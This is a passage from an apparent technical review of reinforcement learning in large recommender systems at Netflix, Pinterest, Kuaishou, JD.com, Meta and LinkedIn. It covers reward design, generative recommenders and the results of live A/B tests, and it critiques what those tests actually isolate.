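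Even these signals can be slow, since a member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first evening and take weeks to finish it. Waiting for the full result would leave the policy out of date, especially for new titles, so a separate model predicts the missing feedback. Suppose finishing a show and giving it a thumbs-up are each worth 1. If the model predicts a 60 percent chance of the first and a 30 percent chance of the second, the policy can train that night on a reward of 0.9. When the member finishes the show, the actual 1 replaces the predicted 0.6.

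Pan and colleagues also report that a better model often scores higher on the proxy reward in offline tests, yet has no effect or a negative one on live measures of long-term satisfaction. They attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match satisfaction, and they adjust the reward until the better model helps. They give no figures. The problem resembles the thumbnail example, in which the early sign improved but retention didn't.

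### Pinterest: saved items that people look at again

Pinterest users browse images called Pins and save the ones they like to their profiles. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) reward recommendations that people save and later look at again. Attribution is fairly simple because a recommendation gets credit only if a user saves the Pin from the recommendations and then views it in their profile within seven days.

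Tapping on a saved Pin is rarer than scrolling past it but more deliberate, since a user may scroll past by accident. The training label is positive if the user saw the Pin again on the day they saved it, or tapped on it within seven days. Same-day sightings amount to 25.8 percent of saves and taps within seven days to 9 percent, with more than half of those taps on the first day. Most positive labels therefore come from users seeing a Pin again on the day they saved it. Taps on later days are better evidence that a user returned, but they amount to only about 4 percent of saves.

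Pinterest's ranker already scored Pins using a weighted sum of predictions for several user actions. Jiang and colleagues added a prediction of the chance that the user saves the Pin and looks at it again, with 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. If an ordinary save has a weight of 1, a Pin with a 4 percent chance of a save and a 0.5 percent chance of a save followed by a revisit scores 0.046 on these two terms. A Pin with chances of 3.5 and 1.5 percent scores 0.054 and ranks higher, although fewer people would save it.

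The A/B test ran from April 29 to June 26, 2025, on Related Pins, the recommendations below a Pin that someone has opened. Each group had about 12 million users.

| Measure | Change in actions per user | Change in number of users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved Pin seen again the same day | +0.65% | +0.93% |
| Saved Pin tapped the same day | +0.95% | +1.17% |
| Saved Pin tapped within seven days | +1.18% | +1.42% |
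| Saves | +0.94% | +0.64% |
| Total time on Pinterest | +0.39% | +0.01% (not significant) |
| Active users | +0.10% | +0.08% |

Much of the rise in taps came from the rise in saves. The number of taps per save within seven days rose by only about 0.24 percent, and same-day taps per save hardly changed. However, the number of people who tapped rose by more than the number who saved. The new ranker also received counts of how often users had revisited each Pin, so the test can't separate the effect of the new target from that of the new data.

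The increase in active users is better evidence of retention, but revisits may not have caused it. Jiang and colleagues found that people who look at a saved Pin sooner are more active over the next month, but acknowledge that active people may come back sooner anyway.

The new target also changed what people saved. Topics with high predicted revisit rates, such as beauty and architecture, gained saves, while finance and health tended to lose them. People often save Pins about crafts, parenting and health but revisit them less. Someone who reads a Pin once and then builds a shelf from it may get more out of it than someone who looks at the same living room five times, but only the repeat visits produce a positive label.

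### Pinterest: deeper sessions, quick exits and new interests

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) described a broader system in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4 percent of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behavior on a single day that predicted this change.

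They measured actions per Pin shown and compared the result with the user's own recent median. Someone who usually taps 5 of every 100 Pins and today taps 8 scores +0.03. Before this adjustment, clicks and light activity across many topics had predicted more future use, but after it they predicted less. Saves, deep activity across topics and following a chain of related Pins still predicted more. These results raise doubts about Google's choice of topic entropy, which gives the same weight to a passing look at a new topic as to a lasting interest in it.

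The system has three kinds of reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** A Pin earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, discounted at each step.
- **Quick exits.** A Pin loses credit if the user opens it, closes it almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards.
- **New uses.** A Pin earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike all their established interests.

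The ranker predicts the first two separately and combines them with its predictions of immediate actions, giving quick exits a negative weight. For new uses, Pinterest doubles the weight of the relevant training examples.

When Pinterest first launched the quick-exit penalty, it applied to any visit to a Pin under one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer measurement period, retention and engagement fell among less regular users. Their visits began to signal interest at closer to half a second, so the penalty had been counting some useful visits as failures. Pinterest relaunched it with a threshold of half a second for these users and one second for regular, or "core", users.

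The home-feed tests used 1.5 percent of traffic for three to four weeks:

| Reward | Successful sessions: core users | Successful sessions: others | Total time: core users | Total time: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Quick exits, relaunched | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

A successful session includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click, so this measure overlaps with the rewards. Weekly active users are a better check on retention, and they rose by 0.1 percent with the deeper-session reward. Adding that reward to the notification ranker raised weekly active users by about 0.11 percent over a control that predicted only immediate engagement. The tests were too short to show whether people who had these deeper sessions were still using Pinterest months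 later.

### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

Google used its surrogates as rewards in a policy-gradient system, whereas Pinterest's rankers are ordinary predictive models trained on labels taken from later events in the log. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest chose this approach partly to avoid policy gradients, which they consider hard to train and deploy across different parts of the service.

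The two approaches are similar because the deeper-session reward is the same kind of discounted sum that REINFORCE uses. A model that predicts this sum for a given user and Pin estimates a Q-value under the old policy. Ranking Pins by that estimate is one round of policy iteration, as with Spotify's stickiness model.

These systems leave out the Bellman recursion, which adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward. Without it, nothing that happens after the window ends counts toward the reward. Suppose a video leads new users to follow a cooking channel within a week, and people who follow that channel tend to stay for a year. A seven-day label leaves out their use after the first week. The recursion could credit the video with the value of being a follower, estimated from other people who already follow the channel. It can also estimate what would happen if the system made better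 choices later, whereas a look-ahead label records only what happened under the old system.

Training on look-ahead labels is more stable than Q-learning. In Q-learning, the target for each update contains the model's own estimates, so one overrated item can raise the estimates for everything that leads to it. A look-ahead label is a recorded event that doesn't change as the model learns, and engineers can check predictions against it directly. The labels also fit into existing rankers. After Pinterest began computing them during training instead of storing them in advance, the time needed to try a new reward fell from about three weeks to two days. Stable training doesn't show that a label is a valid surrogate for long-term value, because a model can also learn a misleading label well.

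Netflix made a similar choice for a ranker built on a large language model. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) weights each training example by how strongly that kind of viewing predicts later visits, wider exploration and sustained use, and by business goals such as the mix of content types. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning, but the team kept the weights because they were simpler, cheaper and more stable. In a four-week test on about 10 percent of traffic, Netflix's main metric rose by 0.006 percent, which was statistically significant. The whole ranker was new, so the test doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

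*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a compromise based on splitting monthly use into three factors:

use per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

Suppose a user spends 2 minutes on each recommendation, sees 10 recommendations per session and has 20 sessions a month, for a total of 400 minutes. A myopic change that raises the time per recommendation to 2.2 minutes but lowers the number of sessions to 17 cuts monthly use to 374 minutes. One method applies reinforcement learning within each session, where rewards come quickly, and adds a bonus at the end of the session based on a separate model of later visits. The recursion then has to cover only one session, but the bonus is still a prediction from old logs and can mislead the policy as any other surrogate can.

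## Reinforcement learning in recommenders that generate items

Pinterest and Netflix avoided policy gradients, but Kuaishou and JD.com have used them in a newer design, the generative recommender. This design replaces separate candidate generators and a ranker with one neural network that takes a user's history and generates items, much as a language model generates text. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's version, OneRec, which by mid-2025 handled about a quarter of the requests on the company's two main apps.

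### Items as short codes

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. Kuaishou has billions of videos and receives new ones constantly, so a vocabulary with one token per video would be huge and always out of date. OneRec instead gives each video a code of three tokens.

To make the codes, a network first turns each video's caption, speech, on-screen text and a few frames into a list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to videos that appeal to the same people. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the videos into 8,192 groups, and a video's group becomes its first token. The algorithm subtracts the group's center from each video's list and clusters the remainders to get the second token, then repeats this for the third. Similar videos share tokens, so what the model learns about one video carries over to the others,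 including new ones.

To recommend a video, OneRec predicts the video's three tokens in order, each from the user's history and the tokens before it. The policy multiplies the three probabilities, so 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give the video a probability of 0.01. This calculation takes three predictions over 8,192 tokens each, whereas YouTube's policy gradient had to estimate a sum over millions of videos. When serving, OneRec keeps the most probable partial codes at each step and produces 512 candidates.

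This version generates each video separately, so it doesn't model how videos compete on a page. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) also describes a OneRec design that generates whole lists.

### Scoring a group of candidates

OneRec first learns to imitate the logging policy, the older system, by predicting the videos it showed. To improve on that policy, OneRec has to choose videos itself, and the log contains no responses to most of those choices. Kuaishou therefore trained a reward model that predicts clicks, likes, long views and other responses to a video. A further layer combines these predictions into one number, the P-Score. The combination can differ from user to user, unlike a sum with fixed weights.

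The training method is a variant of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek developed for language models. For each user, the current policy generates a group of G videos, and the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r_G. The advantage of video i is its score relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four videos score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last video more likely and the first two less likely. The group average replaces a critic, so the system doesn't have to learn Q-values.

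Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, and so would shrinking the differences a hundredfold, to scores of 0.402, 0.403, 0.404 and 0.407. When the candidates are almost equally good, small errors in the reward model can therefore influence training as much as large real differences would.

The policy is trained to increase the group average of

min( w_i A_i, clip(w_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

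where w_i is the importance weight and "clip" keeps it within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good video earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was under the policy that generated it. For bad videos the formula sets no upper limit on w_i, so a single one can cause a huge update. Kuaishou's variant limits the weight there to slightly more than 1 + ε.

After training lowered the probability of bad videos, more than half of the codes OneRec generated matched no video. Each code has three tokens, which allows about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos. As training made some codes less probable, most of the freed probability went to the code that was already most probable, and other valid codes became about as improbable as meaningless ones. Kuaishou added a reward for valid codes, applied to five random outputs out of 128, and the valid share rose to 95 percent.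 Applying the reward to the five most probable outputs failed because the model learned to produce valid codes only among its most probable outputs.

### What reinforcement learning added

Kuaishou compared two versions of OneRec with its existing system for one week, on 5 percent of traffic. One version used the generator alone, and the other also used the reward model to select from the generated candidates.

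| Version | Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator alone | Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| Generator alone | Likes | −2.00% | −2.64% |
| With selection | Time in the app | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| With selection | Likes | +2.43% | +1.49% |
| With selection | Seven-day lifetime | +0.05% | +0.08% |

Kuaishou measures retention by seven-day lifetime, and considers a change of 0.01 percent in it, or 0.1 percent in time spent, significant. OneRec's generator alone matched the old system on time spent but got fewer likes. Nearly all the improvement came from the selection step, which acts as a ranker. The best version of OneRec therefore still has two stages, generation and selection, though it costs only 10.6 percent as much to run as the old pipeline.

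Another experiment used the predicted chance of a view as the only reward and varied the number of candidates. Reinforcement learning raised the gain in time by 0.49 percentage points with 32 candidates, 0.38 with 128 and 0.09 with 512. With more candidates, the system apparently finds most high-scoring videos even without reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making the generator propose those videos sooner.

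A higher predicted reward also didn't always lead to a better result for users. Training on the current policy's outputs instead of the pretrained model's raised the predicted reward by 5.6 percent but time in the app by only about 0.04 percent. *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the policy exploited flaws in the reward.

### Rewards from real viewing

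Once OneRec served a large share of traffic, Kuaishou could train it on real responses to its recommendations. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on how long each person watched. Long videos tend to get more watch time, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches a one-minute video for longer than 90 percent of those earlier viewings, it scores 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of each training batch get an advantage of +1, videos that users marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

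Kuaishou can't recover the original probabilities for videos that the older system chose, so it sets their importance weight to 1. This is the same as training on uncorrected logs, which did badly in YouTube's simulation. Comments on the main app fell by 5.0 percent relative to the first OneRec when the training data came only from the older system, and rose by 6.4 percent when the data included OneRec's own recommendations. The missing correction may explain part of the difference, but fresh responses to a policy's own choices are useful regardless.

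The choice of reward also affected how much each behavior increased. With the same network, training on the reward model raised comments by 15.5 percent and time in the app by 0.27 percent. Training on real viewing raised comments by 0.9 percent and time in the app by 0.30 percent.

Compared with the first version, the complete second version increased time spent on Kuaishou by 0.47 percent and on Kuaishou Lite by 0.74 percent. It also increased seven-day lifetime by 0.069 and 0.034 percent, respectively. It handled only a quarter of the test group's requests in that test. When it handled all requests in a separate group, views of new videos fell by 45 percent on Kuaishou and 37 percent on Kuaishou Lite. Su and colleagues' experiments at Google suggest that such a loss would reduce user satisfaction over time, but a reward based on individual viewings doesn't account for this effect.

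### OxygenREC and the systems of 2026

*OxygenREC* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how JD.com uses a language model to write short shopping instructions in advance, based on a person's profile, location and recent behavior. For young parents in Chengdu around the winter solstice, it might suggest moisture-wicking baby sleepwear where an ordinary recommender would offer winter coats. A smaller model then generates three-token product codes from the stored instruction and the user's history, so customers don't have to wait for the language model.

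The reward adds up scores for valid codes, relevance, diversity and business value, and JD.com's ranker supplies the business value score. Training uses the same group-relative advantage as OneRec, except that a generated product's advantage is set to 0 if it scores above the group average but below the product the customer chose. In the earlier example, if the chosen product had scored 0.75, the advantage of the candidate that scored 0.7 would drop from 1.60 to 0. Hao and colleagues added this rule to reduce reward hacking, although the same ranker still supplies much of the score for both the generated and the chosen product.

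In live tests across six parts of the app, orders rose by 1.5 to 8.0 percent and sales value by 1.5 to 11.8 percent. The control was the existing production system, so the tests don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The design spread further in 2026. Kuaishou applied it to online shopping in *OneMall* (2026), and *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), a successor to JD.com's system, appeared in July. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites other 2026 generative recommenders for livestreams and large-scale advertising.

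### Matching a ranker or planning ahead

Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec and OxygenREC make the generator consistent with a ranker and do not optimize long-term reward. This is accurate for the first OneRec. The P-Score combines predicted responses to one video, and the update contains neither a discount factor nor the value of the user's next state. The training problem is therefore a contextual bandit with a very large set of actions.

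It also fits OxygenREC, whose generator has replaced the earlier stages in one of JD.com's product feeds, while the old ranking stage now supplies the reward. Hao and colleagues write that this ranker, which learns from each customer's requests in order, can increase purchases along the customer's whole path through the app. But the policy receives a score for a single product, and they leave long-term user value to future work.

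OneRec-V2's reward comes from users' actual viewing rather than a ranker's score, but it still covers one video at a time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges that fixed rules connect short-term with long-term reward and that the model does not yet optimize long-term value directly.

GRPO can be used with a long horizon. For example, the invented video service always shows sensational videos, which bring 20 minutes per visit, while informative ones bring 15. In a group with one of each, using these minutes as the reward gives the sensational video an advantage of +1 and the informative one −1. Using the Q-value at γ = 0.9 reverses the signs, because it is about 105 for the sensational video and 110 for the informative one. Estimating Q-values for items that nobody has seen is hard because it requires a model of what users do later.

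Some systems that generate lists use rewards that span multiple sessions. ByteDance's shopping policy uses an estimate of repeat purchases, and the generative flow network from 2024 uses a retention reward.

OneRec's gains in seven-day lifetime also show that retention can rise without planning for it, since better immediate recommendations may bring people back.

### A language model as the planner

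Language models can also do the planning. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a system called LERL, in which the language model Llama-3-8B selects which categories of content to show next. A reinforcement learning policy then picks six items from those categories.

The planner's input includes the categories the user has already received, the user's responses, and three short "reflections" on other users' sessions. After each session, the language model writes a reflection summarizing which choices seemed to help, and the system favors those from sessions with a high total reward. The reflections influence later plans without changing the language model's weights.

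The lower-level policy scores items much as Kuaishou's hyper-action method does, with some randomness for exploration, and excludes items from categories the planner didn't choose. Training uses PPO, which is older than the related GRPO and uses a critic. The critic's target includes the discounted value of the next state, so LERL, unlike OneRec, accounts for future rewards.

Xia and colleagues tested it in KuaiSim, in single sessions of at most 20 steps, with clicks as the reward. They added a rule that shortens a session whenever consecutive slates contain items from the same category.

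| Dataset | Method | Steps per session | Reward per step | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KuaiRand | PPO | 14.4 | 0.593 | 8.3 |
| KuaiRand | DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.720 | 9.8 |
| KuaiRand | LERL | 17.2 | 0.719 | 12.3 |
| KuaiRec | PPO | 11.9 | 0.676 | 8.0 |
| KuaiRec | DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.710 | 9.2 |
| KuaiRec | LERL | 16.4 | 0.637 | 10.5 |

DNaIR is a reinforcement learning method that rewards diversity. LERL's recommendations were no better per step than DNaIR's, and on KuaiRec they were worse. LERL's whole advantage came from longer sessions. The simulator ends sessions early when categories repeat, and LERL's planner is mainly there to avoid repetition. A simple rule that blocks the categories on the previous slate might do nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Newer language models may plan better than Llama-3-8B, but that would be hard to see in this simulator.

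### Gains that have other causes

A widely copied method shows how easily researchers can misjudge what reinforcement learning contributes to a recommender. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2020) added a second output to a network that predicts the user's next item. The second output learns Q-values, with a reward of 1 for a click and 5 for a purchase, and the original output still makes the recommendations. Predictions improved, and the paper attributed this to optimizing for future interactions as well as the current one.

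Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024), in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, found this puzzling because predicting the next logged item doesn't reward planning ahead, as Deffayet and colleagues had argued. Labarca and colleagues proved that a policy with the highest possible cumulative reward can't predict the next logged item better than an ideal supervised model on the same data, and can do arbitrarily worse.

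They then replaced the Q-learning part with simpler training tasks. On RetailRocket, a shopping dataset, they measured how often the item that a customer bought was among the top five predictions:

| Additional training task | Purchased item in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% |
| Q-learning | 19.2% |
| Estimating the value of the logged policy, without improving it | 19.6% |
| Predicting how many items the user has interacted with so far | 19.8% |

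Counting past interactions helped as much as Q-learning, although it involves neither rewards nor future interactions. Labarca and colleagues conclude that the Q-learning task probably helps the network encode the user's history. The original experiments also used a discount factor of only 0.5, which gives a horizon of about two interactions.

In OxygenREC, JD.com's training method put the customer's actual item in the top ten 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. This, too, is evidence that the method predicts better, but not that it optimizes over a longer horizon.

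In the follow-up *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, Rajapakse and Jannach reproduced the earlier results and then tuned the supervised competitors properly. On RetailRocket purchases, the well-tuned supervised network GRU4Rec had the right item in its top five 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for the best reinforcement learning version. Both figures are far above those of Labarca and colleagues because the data preparation differed. On purchases in the Yoochoose dataset, a simple method that looks up similar past sessions reached 61.9 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for GRU4Rec and 33.5 percent for the best reinforcement learning version.

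## What the live experiments measured and how much they gained

Labarca and colleagues showed how easily researchers can misattribute a gain in an offline test to reinforcement learning. Live tests have the same risk, because a policy that plans ahead usually differs from its control in other ways. This matters when judging several deployments in advertising, video, live streaming and notifications.

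### Meta's ad auction

Facebook and similar platforms fill ad slots by auction. The system scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will convert, meaning take the action the ad is for, such as buying or subscribing. The ad with the highest score, f(s, a), wins. The auction is myopic because it counts only immediate conversions.

Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, kept Meta's auction but added a Q-value to the score. Each step is a day, and the reward is 1 for a conversion and 0 otherwise. They estimated Q-values with SARSA, which, like Q-learning, is a temporal-difference method that updates each estimate using the next one. The discount depends on the time between interactions. SlateQ's live test used the same algorithm and also based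 its discount on the time between interactions.

The system keeps about two weeks of each user's history, which Xu and colleagues treat as equivalent to a γ of about 0.8. That gives a horizon of five days by the usual rule of thumb.

The new score is

(1 − α) f(s, a) + α Q(s, a)

with α = 0.96. The Q-value has less influence than this suggests, because f is on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues chose α so that the Q-value supplies less than 8 percent of the score. Suppose that ad A has an f of 10 and a Q-value of 0.02, while ad B has 9.8 and 0.03. The auction alone picks A, but the new score picks B, by 0.421 to 0.419.

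This is one step of policy improvement. If the new score picks a different ad from the auction's choice, that ad has a lower f, so it can win only by having a higher Q-value. Expected cumulative conversions therefore rise if the Q-values are exact. This proof doesn't cover revenue, and when the platform shows an ad with a lower f, it gives up some of the value that the bids represent.

Xu and colleagues ran the test for six weeks with 40 million users in each group. Conversions rose by 4 to 10 percent, while the number of ads shown stayed about the same. But the Q-value includes the immediate conversion as well as later ones. Even with γ = 0, which ignores later conversions, the new score would favor ads likely to convert over ads with high bids, and conversions would probably rise. No group was tested with γ = 0, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from counting later conversions.

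### RecoMind: planning within a session

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing a short horizon with a longer one. The Pinterest researchers started with a supervised model that predicts whether a user will watch, save or hide a video, or leave. They used this model as the user simulator and its predicted chance of a save as the reward. They also copied its weights into the Q-network, so the network initially ranked videos by their immediate chance of a save. They then trained the network using deep Q-learning with γ = 0.75, a horizon of about four videos.

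The live test covered 40 million users of a video streaming platform. Both policies ranked candidates from the same retrieval system. The control ranked them by the predicted chance of a save, and the new policy ranked them by Q-value.

| Measure | Change in simulation | Change in the live test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
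| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | not reported |

Sessions with at least ten interactions also rose by 4.71 percent. Saves per video watched fell by almost 5 percent, even though saves were the reward. A policy that plans ahead could cause this by accepting a lower chance of a save now to keep the user watching and collect more saves in total.

The control was weak, however. Pinterest's usual ranker combines predictions for several actions, but the control used only saves. A ranker that also used long watches and exits might have achieved much of the gain without planning. Ben Ayed and colleagues report no effect on whether people came back the next day.

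### Kuaishou's value of a user and an author

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates long-term value for each pair of user and author, whereas most systems estimate it for each user. An author is someone who posts videos or streams live. Each step is an interaction between the two, and steps may be weeks apart. Four critics estimate future clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts. The policy uses these estimates to choose a weight that raises or lowers the ranking score of the author's items. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the horizon is about ten interactions with the same author.

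Kuaishou stores a limited history for each user, so the team could match only 47 percent of interactions with the pair's previous one. They trained another network to predict the pair's next state, which let the critics learn from every interaction, including the first.

The first live test ran from July to October 2024 on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, another of the company's apps. The treatment group was 20 percent of users, or over 20 million people. Revenue rose 38.6 percent, and the number of people sending gifts each week rose 5.4 percent. If gifts supplied most of the revenue, the average giver spent about 30 percent more.

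The revenue estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 60 percent, and the intervals look doubtful. Li and colleagues say they used the central limit theorem, which should put each estimate in the middle of its interval. But a simpler version's revenue gain of 11.9 percent has an interval from 5.5 to 32.3 percent, the middle of which is 18.9 percent.

In November and December, a second test on Kuaishou's short-video feed raised watch time by 0.131 percent, daily time in the app by 0.083 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. Since 0.021 percent of 400 million people is 84,000, Li and colleagues can't be right that a retention gain of this size reflects "millions of additional active users".

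Neither live test included a version with the discount factor γ = 0. In the simulator, Li and colleagues' method beat the others at every discount factor they tried, so the choice of horizon may have mattered less than the author-level weights and the new features.

### Notifications

Like the mail-order firms, a notification system chooses whether to send or not. A notification may bring a visit today, but too many can lead people to ignore them or turn them off.

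*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a deep Q-network that Facebook trained on its Horizon platform, later renamed ReAgent. It sends a notification when Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by a large enough margin. A controller adjusts this margin to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the policy can't raise activity just by sending more. At first the policy performed as well as the supervised system it replaced, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. *Horizon* reports a significant increase in activity but gives no figures. For people who manage Facebook pages, a similar policy trained on several weeks of data improved daily, weekly and monthly measures.

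*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), from LinkedIn, describes a policy that decides every few hours whether to send the best waiting notification. The policy is rewarded if the user visits before the next decision. It used the same features as the supervised system it replaced. In a one-week test, sessions rose by 0.30 percent, notifications fell by 3.49 percent, and unfollows (users turning off a type of notification) fell by 4.37 percent. Most of the fall in unfollows came from sending fewer notifications, since unfollows per notification fell by only about 1 percent.

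The researchers also trained 128 policies on one simulated log, varying only the training settings. Only 38 of them beat the policy that had produced the log. Planning ahead from old data can easily make a system worse, as LinkedIn also found with real users. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward combines visits and predicted clicks, minus a cost for each notification. LinkedIn tested ordinary deep Q-learning and a conservative version, which adds this penalty to the training loss:

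log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)

The sum runs over both actions. If the network assigns a Q-value of 2 to sending and 1 to dropping, the penalty is 0.31 when the old system sent the notification and 1.31 when it dropped it. Training therefore lowers the value of actions that have high Q-values but rarely appear in the log, where extrapolation errors arise.

| Measure, compared with the supervised system | Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
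| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Both policies planned ahead, but only the cautious one helped, and LinkedIn rolled it out to all users. The other sent more notifications and had fewer weekly users, perhaps because its estimates of the value of sending were too high.

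### The live tests side by side

The table gives one main comparison from each major live test. For systems with a per-step discount factor, the horizon is the rule-of-thumb value.

| System and year | Horizon trained on | Compared with | Users and duration | Measure | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube policy gradient, 2018 | 4 to 10 hours | Same policy without the top-K correction | A share of YouTube users | Watch time | +0.85% |
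| Facebook page-manager notifications, 2018 | Several weeks of data | Supervised models | A share of page managers | Activity | No figure |
| SlateQ on YouTube, 2019 | An undisclosed number of days | Same ranker with immediate engagement | A small share of users, 3 weeks | Engagement | Significant, shown only in a chart |
| LinkedIn notification timing, 2022 | One week of data | Supervised model with the same features | A share of users, 1 week | Sessions | +0.30% |
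| LinkedIn conservative Q-learning, 2022 | One week of data | Tuned supervised system | A share of users | Weekly active users | +0.18% |
| Kuaishou RLUR, 2023 | About 20 sessions | Search for fixed ranking weights | Over 100 days | Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Meta ad auction, 2023 | 14 days, with γ ≈ 0.8 a day | Auction score alone | 40 million per group, 6 weeks | Conversions | +4% to +10% |
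| Spotify podcast row, 2024 | 60 days | Chance of a first listen | 9 weeks | All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| RecoMind, 2025 | About 4 videos | Chance of a save | 40 million | Watches of at least 10 seconds | +15.81% |
| Kuaishou user-author value, 2025 | About 10 interactions with an author | Existing ranking model | 20% of users, 2 months | Weekly retention | +0.021% |
| Kuaishou OneRec, 2025 | One video | Existing multi-stage system | 5% of traffic, 1 week | Time in the app | +0.54% |
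| Pinterest deeper sessions, 2026 | Rest of the session | Ranker without this reward | 1.5% of traffic, 3 to 4 weeks | Weekly active users | +0.1% |

"Long-term" has meant anything from four videos in RecoMind, which may take only a few minutes, to 60 days at Spotify. At YouTube it meant 4 hours. None of these policies trained on rewards as far as six months away.

### What each comparison isolates

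Measuring the value of a longer horizon requires comparing two policies that differ only in how far ahead their rewards reach. Few of these tests come close to that. Both policies in YouTube's top-K test had the same reward and time window, so the gain does not measure the effect of a longer horizon. OneRec's test could not measure it either, because OneRec had no long horizon.

The SlateQ and Spotify tests are the most direct, because the two policies in each test differed mainly in whether they counted later engagement. In both tests, the policy that counted it did better. RecoMind's test is similar in design, but its control was much weaker than a normal ranker. Pinterest also ran fairly direct tests outside its home feed, using control rankers that predicted only immediate engagement. Wang and colleagues report that adding rewards from later in the session raised the share of searches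 that led to a meaningful action by 0.25 percent.

Other experiments lengthened the horizon while also making other changes, such as RLUR's personalized ranking weights, the extra weight on immediate conversions at Meta and the new features in Kuaishou's user-author model. LinkedIn's supervised systems already predicted visits and had been tuned to balance short-term and long-term engagement, so its tests compare two ways of trying to increase future visits.

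### Reading small percentages

A gain of a fraction of a percent can matter on a very large app. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed, which has more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day in the app. A new model for choosing among candidate lists raised time in the app by 0.351 percent. That is about 25 seconds per person per day, which a user would hardly notice, but it would add up to nearly 3 million hours a day if everyone received the change.

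Gains in retention are smaller still. If 80 percent of users normally come back the next day, RLUR's relative gain of 0.053 percent means that about 4 more of every 10,000 users come back.

Retention gains are also hard to measure. In the SWIM test, seven-day retention rose by 0.048 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.09 percent. The interval was this wide even though 5 percent of the app's traffic is about 20 million people. Kuaishou's researchers have called a retention change of 0.01 percent significant, but the margin of error here was about 0.04 percent. Reducing it to 0.01 percent would take roughly 16 times as much data.

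Each percentage gain has a different base, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. Even Spotify's two podcast tests can't be compared directly, since one measured listening to a single show and the other measured all podcast listening. RecoMind's 15.81 percent gain is in video watches, which are far easier to increase than the share of people who return the next week. The strength of the control also matters, since a company that has tuned its ranker for years has less left to gain than one whose control ranks by a single prediction.

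A gain in one part of an app can come with a loss elsewhere. For example, Pinterest's first quick-exit penalty on the home feed reduced engagement in other parts.

### Novelty, selection and what nobody measured

People may explore an unfamiliar feed for a few days and then go back to their old habits. This novelty effect can make the results of a one-week test look too good. Slow effects, like the one at Spotify, cause the opposite error.

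A gain that grows over time may come from the policy improving rather than from users forming habits. Facebook's notification policy improved partly because it kept retraining on its own data, and RLUR's widening lead could have a similar cause. A company could check by giving the policy to a new group of users late in the test. If they respond as strongly as people who have had it for months, the gain grew because the policy improved, not because users changed.

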